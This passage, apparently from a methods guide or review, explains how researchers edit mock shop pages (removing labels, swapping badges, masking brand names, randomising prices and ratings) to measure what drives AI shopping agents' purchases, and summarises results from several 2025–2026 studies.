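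A strong preference can hide a position effect. If an agent already buys a product 99 per cent of the time, moving it to a better slot can add at most one percentage point. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's finding that, on questions with right answers, position bias was detectable only in models with an accuracy of roughly 60 to 95 per cent. More accurate models picked the right answer almost regardless of where it was. An experimenter looking for position effects should therefore use products that are nearly equal in appeal, and should not take a null result with one outstanding product as evidence that the agent ignores position.

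Shuffling the headphones would test whether the frugality result came from agents only taking the first listing. If it did, the average price percentile of their purchases would rise from 9.4 to around 50. If the average stayed near 9.4, the first-listing explanation would be wrong. But each product keeps its discount label, brand name and star rating when the order changes, so an agent that buys whatever has a discount label could produce the same result as one that chooses low prices. To tell those two apart, the experimenter has to change what the listings say.

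## Editing the page and removing cues

If a discount label led agents to buy the headphones in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' shop, agents should buy them less often from a copy of the page without the label. To test this, the experimenter has to remove the label from the copy without changing anything else.

### Intercepting the page

The experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* used a program called ABxLab, which sits between the agent and a website. Each time the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, looks up its address in a configuration file, makes any edits listed there and passes the resulting code to the agent. The experimenter runs the task on the original and edited versions and compares how often the agent chose each option.

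A browser extension can also edit pages on live sites. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) used one to add misleading design features to 55 consumer websites. In a mock shop such as ACES, the experimenter controls the software that draws the page, so there is no need to intercept it.

An edit has to cover every page where the feature appears. If a label is removed from the search results but stays on the product page, the agent may still read it. On a live site, trials should also alternate between the original and edited versions, because prices and stock can change from day to day.

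Estimating a small difference precisely takes many runs. Suppose an agent buys carton A in 50 of 100 runs on the original milk page, and in 35 of 100 runs without the discount label. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 28.5. With 400 runs on each version and the same purchase rates, the interval would be about 8 to 22.

### Adding, removing, equalising and swapping

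Experimenters can edit a cue in four ways, and each answers a different question.

| Edit | Example on the milk page | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Put a discount label on carton C | How far the label can raise the share of a carton that lacked it |
| Remove | Take the label off carton A | How much of A's share depended on the label, given the rest of the page |
| Equalise | Give all three cartons the same price | What the agent goes by when price cannot separate the cartons |
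| Swap | Move the label from A to B | Whether the choice follows the label or the carton |

Removing a cue can make it look unimportant if another cue favours the same product. Suppose the three cartons are alike except that A has a discount label and a bestseller badge, each of which adds 2 to its score in the conditional logit. The agent buys A 96 per cent of the time. Without the label, it still buys A 79 per cent of the time, a drop of about 18 points. If A had never had the badge, removing the label would have cut its share from 79 to 33 per cent. The label's weight is the same with or without the badge, but its effect in percentage points is more than twice as large without it.

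Swapping the label between products separates the label's weight from each product's appeal. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B buys A 80 per cent of the time when A has the label and 40 per cent when B has it. The odds of buying A are 4 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. If the label has the same weight on either product, it multiplies the odds by *m* in the first case and divides them by *m* in the second, so *m*² = 4 / 0.67 = 6 and *m* is about 2.45. Dividing 4 by 2.45 gives odds of 1.63, so without any label the agent would buy A about 62 per cent of the time.

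Adding a cue usually means adding words, and extra words may affect the choice whatever they say. When Buecheler and colleagues gave GPT-4o two similar products at the same price, it always chose the one described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. But it also chose a product with an extra neutral sentence almost every time. The two sentences seemed equally effective until the researchers raised the price of the product that carried them. GPT-4o stopped choosing the product with the neutral sentence when it cost about 2 per cent more than the other, but kept choosing the one with the best-seller claim until the difference reached about 13 per cent.

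Two more controls helped explain the difference. When the rival product had a neutral sentence of the same length, the best-seller claim still had an effect of about 10.6 per cent. When both products had neutral sentences, neither sentence had an effect of more than about 1 per cent. Most of the claim's effect therefore came from its content.

### Fifty pairs, ten messages, 17 models

Cherep and colleagues ran the largest set of edited-page experiments, using ABxLab to test 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. The agent started with two product pages from a test shop open in separate tabs. It read the pages as code, without images, and had to add "the best product" to the cart. That wording may have drawn some attention to ratings.

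The researchers tested ten nudges, which are small changes in presentation that can steer a choice without removing any options. Each was a sentence under the product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or "This product is a limited edition". Others were about an expert recommendation, free shipping or the availability of a newer version. For each of 50 product pairs, the sentence appeared on the first product, on the second, or on neither. This gave 1,500 combinations, and the researchers tested each model on all of them under three regimes.

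In the original regime, the two products came from the same category, with prices up to 50 per cent apart and ratings up to 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. For the second regime, the researchers selected new pairs with equal ratings. For the third, they kept those pairs and edited the prices to be equal as well.

The table gives results in percentage points for GPT-5, o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model), and the 30 people the researchers recruited to make 50 choices each. In the bottom row for each model, "cheaper" means the product that cost less before the edit.

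| Chooser and regime | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5, ratings matched | −2.1 | n/a | 75.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5, ratings and prices matched | −5.1 | n/a | −9.0 | 53.3 |
| o3, original | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| o3, ratings matched | −1.2 | n/a | 83.3 | 18.7 |
| o3, ratings and prices matched | −4.1 | n/a | −11.7 | 48.4 |
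| People, original | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

For GPT-5, the effect of a nudge rose from 13 to 22 to 53 points as the products became more alike. The first increase is hard to interpret because the products changed along with the ratings. The second increase is due to equalising the prices, since the product pairs stayed the same.

The price edit also shows that both models had been responding to the price itself. Cheaper products often differ from expensive ones in other ways, such as brand or specifications, and an agent might have preferred those features. But once the displayed prices were equal, neither model had a detectable preference for the product that had been cheaper.

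This is better evidence of attention to price than the handful of purchases in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, but it isn't quite evidence of frugality. In a separate test, Cherep and colleagues varied the price gap and found that being clearly cheaper helped a product, but widening the gap further added little. An agent trying to save its user money should care more about saving $50 than 50 cents. A simple rule of choosing the cheaper product would explain the result at least as well as frugality.

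### A fixed weight can have a growing effect

The researchers suggest that agents use ratings first, then price if the ratings are equal, and nudges last. But the nudge effect would also grow if agents gave every cue a fixed weight, as in the example with the label and the badge.

The GPT-5 results allow a rough check. The regression compares the two products within each trial, so an effect of 53 points means GPT-5 chose the nudged product about 77 per cent of the time and the other about 23 per cent. In a conditional logit, the nudge would add about 1.2 to a product's score. Being cheaper would add about 2.3, based on the price effect when only ratings were equal.

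With these weights, GPT-5 would buy the nudged product 97 per cent of the time when it was cheaper and 25 per cent when it was more expensive. The average is 61 per cent, an effect of 22 points. This matches the measured effect of 21.7 points, so GPT-5 could have treated the nudge the same way in both regimes.

The same calculation is less accurate for other models. It predicts 14 points for o3, where the measured effect was 19, and 23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it was 37. It also ignores differences between the pairs and between the ten messages. Still, a nudge effect in percentage points applies only to the kind of page on which it was measured, so an experimenter who wants to compare pages should also report the weights.

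### People and agents on the same pairs

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more easily swayed than people. The average effect of order, rating, price and nudges was about 7 points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for the most sensitive. The difference between agents and people is very large for ratings.

Whether nudges affect models more than people depends on the model. People were tested only in the original regime, where nudges moved their choices by 9.9 points. The effects for GPT-5 (13.4 points) and o3 (7.7) are close to that, while the effect for Claude Sonnet 4 (37.2) is much larger. GPT-5's 53-point effect can't be compared with people's, because people were never asked to choose between products with equal prices and ratings. The human estimates are also imprecise; only the nudge effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it came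 mostly from one message.

That message called the product a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. It was also the strongest of the ten for the agents, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim.

### Random badges in ACES

Besides the Overall Pick badge, Allouah and colleagues used ACES to test a "Sponsored" tag and a message saying that only a few of a product were left. On each page, the software randomly chose between one and four products for the tag, one of the rest for the badge, and another for the message.

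The table shows how each badge would change the purchase rate of a product that an agent otherwise buys 10 per cent of the time. The scarcity figures come from applying the published weights to the same baseline.

| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Only a few left | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

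The sponsored tag reduced purchases by all three models. The scarcity message had a clear effect only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which avoided products that carried it. When the models received the product data as text, they still favoured the Overall Pick and penalised sponsored products, so these responses did not depend on how the badges looked.

The penalty for a sponsored tag is estimated with the product kept in the same slot. On a real site, the seller pays for the tag and a better position together, and the position could easily raise the product's chance of being chosen by more than the tag lowers it.

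Every page had an Overall Pick, so the experiment compares products with and without the badge, but not pages with and without it. The page comparison comes from the logit formula instead. No product had two badges, so the experiment cannot show how agents treat a sponsored product that is also the Overall Pick.

Results for scarcity vary between studies. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95 per cent of trials when prices were equal, while Claude Sonnet chose it in 19 per cent. GPT-4o's choices may have had little to do with scarcity, since a neutral sentence was just as effective.

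Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, tested eight kinds of promotion on four models. Only ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. According to the trade body Global Retail Alliance, the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each completed 1,000 simulated shopping rounds for each of four products.

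### Preselected groceries

Later models also respond strongly to cues. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,600 agents shopped in a mock grocery shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one condition, the page opened with one product in each pair already selected. In another, one product carried a label for the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

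The researchers showed half the agents the cue on one set of products and the other half the cue on the other set, so if the cue had no effect, agents would choose the marked products 50 per cent of the time. They chose the preselected products in about 92 per cent of cases with reasoning switched off and 86 per cent with reasoning set to high. For the satisfaction label, the figures were 96 and 98 per cent respectively.

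The shop described each product with a picture and a short text, so agents may have had little besides the cues to base their choices on. In ABxLab, nudges mattered less when products also differed in price and ratings, and the same might be true of these cues.

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of preselection and slightly strengthened the effect of the customer satisfaction label. An agent that thinks harder has no obvious reason to keep a product just because it was preselected, but it could reasonably treat customer satisfaction as evidence of quality. The drop for preselection came mainly from each company's larger model, and the rise for the satisfaction label came mainly from the smaller ones.

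### A fake deal among the Christmas presents

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported on a November 2026 test in which the experimenter removed a whole listing. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for six kinds of Christmas present. Each shelf had ten invented listings, most of them identical except for one advantage, such as a higher rating, a lower price or an award. One was an obvious fake, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the usual. The fake candle cost $6, and the others cost $24 to $40.

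The agents bought the fake on 37 per cent of the 3,240 trips when it was on the shelf. Claude Opus never bought it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon bought it on 16 per cent of trips, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 22 per cent and Claude Haiku on 60 per cent.

The order of the listings changed on every trip. When the fake came first, the agents bought it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in other positions. The request mattered about as much:

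| Request | Share of trips on which the agent bought the fake |
|---|---|
| No preference | 19% |
| The very best | 40% |
| The best value | 53% |

The fake was missing from another 2,916 trips. The listing with the highest rating, 4.9 stars, then accounted for 78 per cent of purchases, and the one with a lower price for 16 per cent. Agents bought the listing with a crossed-out "was" price only once. If agents generally followed discount labels, as some did in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' shop, this listing should have sold better. But it was competing with a higher rating and a real discount, and might have sold well without them.

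The article concludes that "the rating decides". The results without the fake support this for ordinary listings. They don't show why agents bought the fake, which had the best rating, a huge number of reviews and the lowest price. To find out, the experimenter would have to give the fake a normal price on some shelves and a normal rating on others.

Buying the fake also isn't clearly a mistake about the user's wishes, because an agent that believed the listing and wanted good value should have chosen it. The test is better evidence of whether agents trust the data on a page.

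This is weaker evidence than the academic experiments. One person designed and ran the test over two days, on invented shops, and the article gives no confidence intervals. But the models are recent, and the author published every request and answer, so others can check the counts.

### Badges that tell the agent something

An agent that buys more products with an Overall Pick badge may be acting reasonably, since on a real site the badge may go to products that people like and rarely return. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badge at random, so it had no link with quality in their experiment, but the agent had no way of knowing this. Randomisation shows that the badge caused the purchase, but not whether the agent treated the badge as evidence or followed it out of habit.

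One test is to make a cue's information irrelevant. Buecheler and colleagues put the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine. GPT-4o stopped choosing the machine at a price premium of 1.9 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent when the recommendation came from suitable experts. If the model had responded only to the word "recommended", the two premiums would have been about equal.

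Another design holds the information constant and changes its form. With prices equal, GPT-4o chose the product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over the one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns" in 72 per cent of trials. Replacing a percentage with a fraction made no difference.

Financial offers are harder to classify because they change what the user gets. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a good reason to choose a box of cookies but a weaker one to choose a camera. Cherep and colleagues found that, with ratings and prices matched, the offer's effect was 58 points for consumable goods and 49 for durable ones. The agents took some account of whether a second item would be useful, though perhaps not enough.

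### Edits the agent doesn't believe

An agent may also disregard an edit that looks like an error. In one set of tests, Allouah and colleagues showed models eight identical products and reduced the price of one. With a 10 per cent discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 still chose a full-price product about a third of the time. Some models that passed over the cheaper product attributed its price to a "display error" or a "pricing error". It would be a mistake to count these choices as indifference to price, because the models registered the discount but treated it as an error.

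Newer models made fewer such errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 made none at a 10 per cent discount. Errors also generally became less common when all eight prices varied. One odd price among eight identical products may look suspicious, whereas varied prices look more like those in a real shop.

In Search Engine Journal's test, the models wrote 315 times that a deal looked doubtful but still bought the fake in 137 of those cases. They could have asked the user a question first, and did so ten times, always about the size of the slippers.

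Experimenters can ask people whether an edit looks real. Guo and colleagues had 29 people use their altered websites, and most did not notice the additions. This is reassuring about the design, but an agent that reads the underlying code could find traces of the edit that people can't see on the finished page.

### What takes over when a cue is gone

Removing a cue leaves the agent to choose by whatever remains. In ABxLab, Llama 4 Maverick had a 65-point preference for the higher-rated product in the original regime. With ratings matched, it had a 93-point preference for the cheaper one. The second result alone would suggest that its choices depended mainly on price.

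Viewing order can also matter more when other cues are removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no order effect in the original regime. With ratings matched, the product viewed first had a 10.5-point disadvantage, which grew to 47.4 points when prices were matched too. In each of the matched regimes, 13 of the 17 models were sensitive to order, and most favoured the product they viewed second. This may be partly for convenience, since the second page is already open when the agent has seen both.

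GPT-4.1 Nano had an order effect of about 90 points in favour of the first product in every regime. Ratings, prices and nudges hardly affected its choices. Editing the listings reveals little else about a model like this.

Removing badges, price differences and rating differences therefore does not create a neutral page that reveals an agent's real preferences. To see how the cues work together, an experimenter can vary several at once and test every combination. Varying the label (present or absent), the price (high or low) and the carton's position (first or last) on the milk page gives eight versions, and ten such features would give 1,024.

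Buecheler and colleagues varied whether product descriptions shown to GPT-4o included a popularity claim, an expert recommendation or a scarcity message, each one sentence long. They replaced any missing sentence with a neutral one to keep the number of sentences constant. They found no sign that any sentence changed the weight of another, but with only six product pairs, they could not rule out moderate interactions. The fixed-weight calculation for GPT-5 assumes that there are no such interactions.

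## Hiding or swapping brand names

A brand name is an environmental cue, but much of its effect depends on a model prior, in this case what the model learned about the brand in training. "Duracell" means little to a model that has never read about batteries, so the name relies on prior knowledge more than a discount label such as "20% off" does. An experimenter can delete the name as easily as the label, but doing so removes both the cue and the prior's influence on the choice.

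Each brand name has its own weight in an agent's choice, whereas a badge can have roughly the same weight on any product. In ACES, the constant for each product combines the brand name's weight with those of the product's picture and everything else the researchers left unchanged.

### Four ways to change a name

| Edit | Example on the milk page | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Call the cartons "Brand 1", "Brand 2" and "Brand 3" | How much the choice depended on names at all |
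| Invent | Sell carton A under a made-up name | What a known name adds over one the model has never met |
| Exchange | Print A's name on B's listing and B's on A's | Whether the choice follows the name or the rest of the listing |
| Generic label | Write "national brand" and "local dairy" | How the agent responds to a type of brand |

A brand name tends to appear in more places than the product title. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) turned a product page into a template with placeholders for the brand, the product, its technologies, its codes and the web address. An agent that works from screenshots could also read the logo on the packaging.

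Even when names are hidden, a model may recognise the brand from the remaining facts. Monaco and colleagues removed the names from each page and asked four models which brand it belonged to. The models were right 38 per cent of the time, and every time for two pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, ran a similar check on short product profiles. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite identified well-known internet providers in 52 to 56 per cent of cases, against about 10 per cent by chance, but neither of the two models tested ever identified a small software vendor. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model choosing a product isn't asked to guess the brand.

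### Screening the invented names

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini invent 30 brand names for each type of product. They dropped any name with more than 100 Google results, then asked all three models in the experiment about the rest and dropped any that prompted specific product knowledge. Monaco and colleagues required invented brands to have no registered Italian web domain and to share no distinctive word or root with the real brands.

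A name that passes these checks is unfamiliar but not necessarily neutral. Chu and Hou's list includes "PureGlow Essence" and "EcoSun Essence", which suggest certain qualities and perhaps sound machine-made. Using several invented names for the same product would show whether the result depends on the name. Real brands too obscure for the model to recognise would be another useful control.

The known brand also needs checking. Chu and Hou asked the models for their top five brands. The chosen brand appeared in every list in English, but in Chinese the sunscreen brand EltaMD appeared in at most 20 per cent of lists.

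### One real brand and nine invented ones

Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash text lists of ten skincare products. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. All ten had the same ingredients and price, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The prompt described a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked for one recommendation.

The real brand won all 670 valid trials, in English and Chinese, for all four types of product. It would have won about 10 per cent of them if there had been no preference for the name. It also won every valid trial in a smaller test with charging cables and batteries.

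EltaMD won every time in Chinese too, although the models rarely listed it among their top brands in that language. Apparently, a brand can win without being one the model would list first, as long as it is the only option the model recognises.

The models may instead have been avoiding unknown names. Chu and Hou argue against this because small advantages were enough for an invented brand to win, and because Anker cables were harder to beat than Duracell batteries. Neither point is decisive, because small advantages would also outweigh a mild distrust of unknown names, and ratings may matter less for cables than for batteries.

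### Making the unknown product better

The researchers then offered one real and one invented brand at a time, and varied whether each had good or bad specifications.

| Real brand | Invented brand | Share choosing the real brand |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 96.6% |
| Good | Bad | 95.8% |
| Bad | Good | 3.0% |
| Bad | Bad | 96.7% |

The brand name determined the choice when the products were equally good or equally bad, but had almost no influence when the invented brand was clearly better.

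These results also show a limit of the conditional logit. If one invented brand wins about 3 or 4 per cent of the time against an otherwise equal real brand, the logit implies that nine together should win at least that often, or 20 or more of the 670 trials, but they won none. A familiar name may stand out more among nine unfamiliar ones than beside a single rival, so that its weight depends on the other brands on the page. The different wording of the two tasks could also have contributed.

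In another test, Chu and Hou improved the invented brand on one attribute at a time, in four steps.

| Attribute improved | Invented brand's share, products equal | Smallest advantage | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 76.6% |

The estimate that an invented brand needs only 0.075 extra stars to win half the time comes from drawing a straight line between equal ratings and the smallest advantage tested, with no measurements in between. A model that takes the higher-rated product and uses the name only to break ties would switch to the invented brand at even the smallest advantage. The results look more like such a rule than like a brand worth a certain number of stars, because choices change sharply at the first advantage tested and only slightly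 after it.

The models also differed widely, so the average of "less than a tenth of a star" describes Claude Sonnet poorly. With the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 83 per cent, but Claude only 22 per cent. Claude's figure levelled off at 42.5 per cent, so on ratings alone it still chose the real brand most of the time.

The wording of the task may have favoured the better product. Chu and Hou's published template for choosing between two products includes the instruction to decide "based on description, price, rating, and review count". If these tests used that template, the models' instructions listed every product attribute except the name.

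### The same page under different names

Products on a real site are rarely identical. Monaco and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a shopping question in Italian and five full product pages to rank. Four pages stayed the same throughout, while the fifth appeared under its real name, an invented name, or the name of a better-known or less-known real brand. They balanced the order of the pages and repeated the test for 24 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty.

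| Comparison | Positions gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand and product name over invented ones | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| Real brand over invented brand, both with an invented product name | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less-known real brand over invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Better-known over less-known real brand | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
| Rewritten text over original text | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

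The page's average rank was 3.21 under its real name and 3.65 under the invented one. This difference of 0.44 positions is a much smaller effect than 670 wins out of 670, but larger than the 0.27 positions the page lost when it moved from first to last in the list. A name may matter most when the products are otherwise alike, which would explain the difference between the two studies, but their models and tasks also differed.

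The rewrites tested whether better writing could make up for an unknown name. GPT-5.5 gave the page a clearer structure, smoother sentences or a more authoritative tone, without adding or removing facts. None of these changes moved the page by more than a few hundredths of a position. Chu and Hou found false claims more effective. When they gave an invented brand a made-up clinical trial and otherwise equal specifications, the models chose it 73 per cent of the time.

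All these rankings took place with web search off. Monaco and colleagues compared search on and off in a separate audit of 19,200 answers from three search engines built on language models. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on. Web search did not weaken the advantage of popular brands, but the audit can't show whether that advantage came from their names, their products or their coverage online.

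The audit found an effect of popularity, but the name swap found no clear effect. The better-known brands in the swap typically had about 240 times as many Google searches as the less-known ones, so the difference in popularity was large enough to matter. Popularity may affect which brands an agent considers more than which it picks from a fixed set. In the travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search included 45 per cent of the most popular brands it later mentioned, compared with 7 per cent of the least popular.

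But a search step can also disadvantage a known brand. Chu and Hou tested one that gave the models only the five descriptions closest in meaning to the user's request. When no rival used marketing claims, the real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it.

### Familiarity, popularity and quality

An agent might favour a brand because it knows the name, because the brand sells more, or because what it has learned about the brand is fair evidence of the product's quality. Chu and Hou say their experiment doesn't separate how often a brand's name appeared in training from what the model learned about the brand.

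Showing a well-known brand's name sometimes lowers its ranking, which familiarity alone cannot explain. Chen and Koudas gave models five product profiles to rank, with the names shown or hidden. When the names were shown, GPT-5.4 nano placed the cable company Spectrum in its top three 33 percentage points less often and Google Fiber 12 points more often. The questions were often about fibre internet, so the model may have ranked Spectrum lower because it is a cable company.

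In another version, the researchers rotated the names across the profiles and told the model that the names were random and carried no information. The same profile reached the top three in 80 per cent of answers under one name and 39 per cent under another. If the model had used names only as evidence about the product, it should have stopped using them once told this. But, as with the instruction to ignore position, the model may not have been able to disregard the names.

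Popularity doesn't fully explain the choices either. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand named most often differed from the brand picked most often. Models named Nike but picked Brooks, for example, and named Chrome but picked Firefox. The models saw no product listings or prices, so their answers show which brands they favour without those cues. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that eight models had a preference for critically acclaimed films that public visibility could not explain.

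Parikh also looked at three open models after each stage of their training. The recommended brand gained 11 to 24 points over the best-known one during preference optimisation, when a model learns which of two answers is better. Yet the training examples contained almost no brand recommendations. In the 260,000 answer pairs used for one family of models, the better answer named the brand in question only three times. Counting brand names in training data may therefore be a poor way to predict which brands a model will choose.

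Some preferences look like judgements about expertise. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached the names of online shops to otherwise equivalent products. Models chose the product labelled Best Buy 97 per cent of the time for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries, although the shop was equally familiar and popular in both cases. The paper also replaced the names of news sources with follower counts, which show popularity without identifying the source. Some models preferred sources with more followers, and others preferred sources with fewer.

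The oldest of these experiments replaced brand names with generic labels. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, had four models complete sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks and electronics. The models tended to pair global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. Replacing names such as Nike with just "global brand" or "local brand" generally made the association stronger, so it did not depend on local names being rare in the training data. However, the named version also included the label in brackets after each name, so the experiment never tested names alone.

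When the prompt gave the user's country and said that both brands cost the same, GPT-4o suggested the local brand 75 per cent of the time, while Gemma 7B suggested the global one 77 per cent of the time. More recently, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* that Gemini and GPT models clearly favoured American brands and cultural items, while DeepSeek was more balanced. In tests of American models, an apparent preference for known brands may therefore partly be a preference for American ones.

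### Comparisons that would separate the three

An experimenter could choose brands for which the explanations disagree. Each row below assumes listings that are identical apart from what the row describes.

| Comparison | Familiarity predicts | Popularity predicts | Quality predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling brand with a poor reputation against an invented name | Best-seller | Best-seller | Invented name |
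| Two equally familiar brands with equal reputations but different sales | No difference | Bigger seller | No difference |
| Milk from a famous battery maker against milk under an invented name | Battery maker | Battery maker | Little difference |
| Known and invented brands, with trusted tests showing equal quality | Known brand | Known brand | Little difference |

Monaco and colleagues' comparison of better-known and less-known brands comes closest to the second row, but they did not match the brands on reputation.

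Real brands that differ in only one respect are hard to find, because brands that sell a lot also tend to appear in more text and get more praise. With an open model, an experimenter could instead add training text about invented brands. Three invented dairies could appear equally often in this text, one in favourable reviews, one in plain business directories and one in reports of its large sales. If the model then preferred all three by the same margin over a dairy absent from its training text, familiarity would be the best explanation.

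### Is it wrong to prefer the known brand?

When nothing else differs, choosing the known brand may be sensible. The user loses nothing by it, according to the page, and a company with a reputation to lose may be less likely to sell a bad product or fake its reviews. The 670 wins therefore can't be counted as mistakes. They also don't show that the preference is strong, because a model with a slight preference for known names would produce the same result if it nearly always acted on that preference.

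When the unknown product is better, an agent that follows the brand name chooses a worse product. If the agent switches to the unknown product, the name was only a tie-breaker. If it stays with the known brand, the name outweighs at least that much of an advantage, as it usually did for Claude Sonnet when the unknown product had a higher rating.

The result is harder to interpret when a good reputation could reasonably make up for the difference. A cautious shopper might trust 4.5 stars on a familiar brand more than 4.6 on an unfamiliar one. But caution is a less convincing explanation for models that dropped the known brand because of a clinical trial they could not check.

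The user's requirements provide a clearer standard. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had agents on 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. They studied preferences for the websites offering the items, not for brands. They first identified which sites each model preferred among results that met the same requirements, then compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the agent chose the worse result 68 per cent of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2 per cent of the time. Both figures are medians across models and types of search, and count only cases in which the agent selected one of the two.

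Differences between the items could explain part of this gap, but the site names mattered too. Hiding them weakened the preference, and putting a preferred site's name on the same result made agents choose it more often.

Even here, the agents may have been making a reasonable guess. The researchers judged each result by its title and a short extract, so a hotel that seemed to lack a pool may have had one that the text didn't mention. Supplying the missing information weakened the preference, which suggests that agents were partly using the site's name to guess missing details.

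A stricter test would provide all the product information the agent needs, so it would have nothing to infer from the brand. For example, the user could ask for lactose-free milk on a page where the national brand's milk is listed as containing lactose and an unknown dairy's as lactose-free, which would make the national brand the wrong choice regardless of its reputation.

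## Measuring how an agent trades one attribute against another

On most shopping pages, no product is best in every respect. The cheapest carton of milk may have the lowest rating, so an agent has to trade one attribute against another. The rate at which it trades them affects what the user pays. An agent that accepts a 5 per cent higher price for an extra tenth of a star will fill a different cart from one that accepts a 50 per cent higher price, even though both prefer low prices and high ratings.

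Experimenters can use a conjoint design to estimate how much of one attribute an agent will give up for more of another. They describe each option by several attributes, set the attributes' values at random and independently of one another, record many choices, and estimate from those choices how much weight the agent gave each attribute.

### Why price and rating must vary separately

In real shops, cheap products often have lower ratings. Suppose each extra dollar in the price of a carton of milk comes with an extra quarter of a star, and an agent tends to buy the expensive cartons. In the conditional logit, each extra dollar then changes a carton's score by the price weight plus a quarter of the rating weight. Weights of −1 per dollar and 8 per star give a total of +1, as do weights of 0 and 4, or +1 and 0. An agent with the first pair of weights dislikes high prices, one with the second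 ignores price, and one with the third likes high prices, yet all three make the same choices.

Allouah and colleagues broke this link in their ACES shop. They started from real Amazon listings and multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between 0.74 and 1.35. They also moved each rating up or down by as much as 80 per cent of its distance from five stars, so a product with 4.5 stars could end up between 4.1 and 4.9. They changed the number of reviews by a separate random factor. A product whose rating went up was therefore as likely to become cheaper as more expensive.

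### The full formula

The score of product *j* on page *i* in ACES is

U_ij = β_pos · x_ij + Σ β_tag · tag_ij + β_price · ln(price_ij) + β_rating · rating_ij + β_reviews · ln(reviews_ij) + θ_j + ε_ij

| Term | What it adds to the score |
|---|---|
| β_pos · x_ij | The row and column values of the product's slot |
| Σ β_tag · tag_ij | The weight of any badge the product carries |
| β_price · ln(price_ij) | The effect of price, with a 10 per cent rise counting the same at $5 as at $500 |
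| β_rating · rating_ij | The effect of the star rating |
| β_reviews · ln(reviews_ij) | The effect of the number of reviews, with each doubling counting the same |
| θ_j | A constant for the product |
| ε_ij | A random term for everything else |

Economists call the constant θ_j a product fixed effect. It absorbs the product's usual price as well as its brand and picture, so the price weight comes only from comparing pages where a product costs more than usual with pages where it costs less. The price weight does not show whether an agent prefers basic washing machines to premium ones, because the constants include that preference. An agent with a large price weight could still buy mostly premium machines.

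If the random term has a type I extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped, choice shares follow the formula from the milk example. This assumption also implies that the odds of choosing one product over another do not depend on what else is on the page, which may not be true of real agents.

When only price varies, its weight is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose two cartons are identical except that one costs $3.00 and the other $3.60, and the agent buys the cheaper one in 57 of 100 runs. The odds are 57/43, or 1.33, and their logarithm is 0.28. The logarithms of the two prices differ by 0.18, so the price weight is −0.28/0.18, or about −1.5. When several attributes vary at once, a computer uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable.

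Allouah and colleagues fitted the formula to between 3,700 and 4,000 choices for each model.

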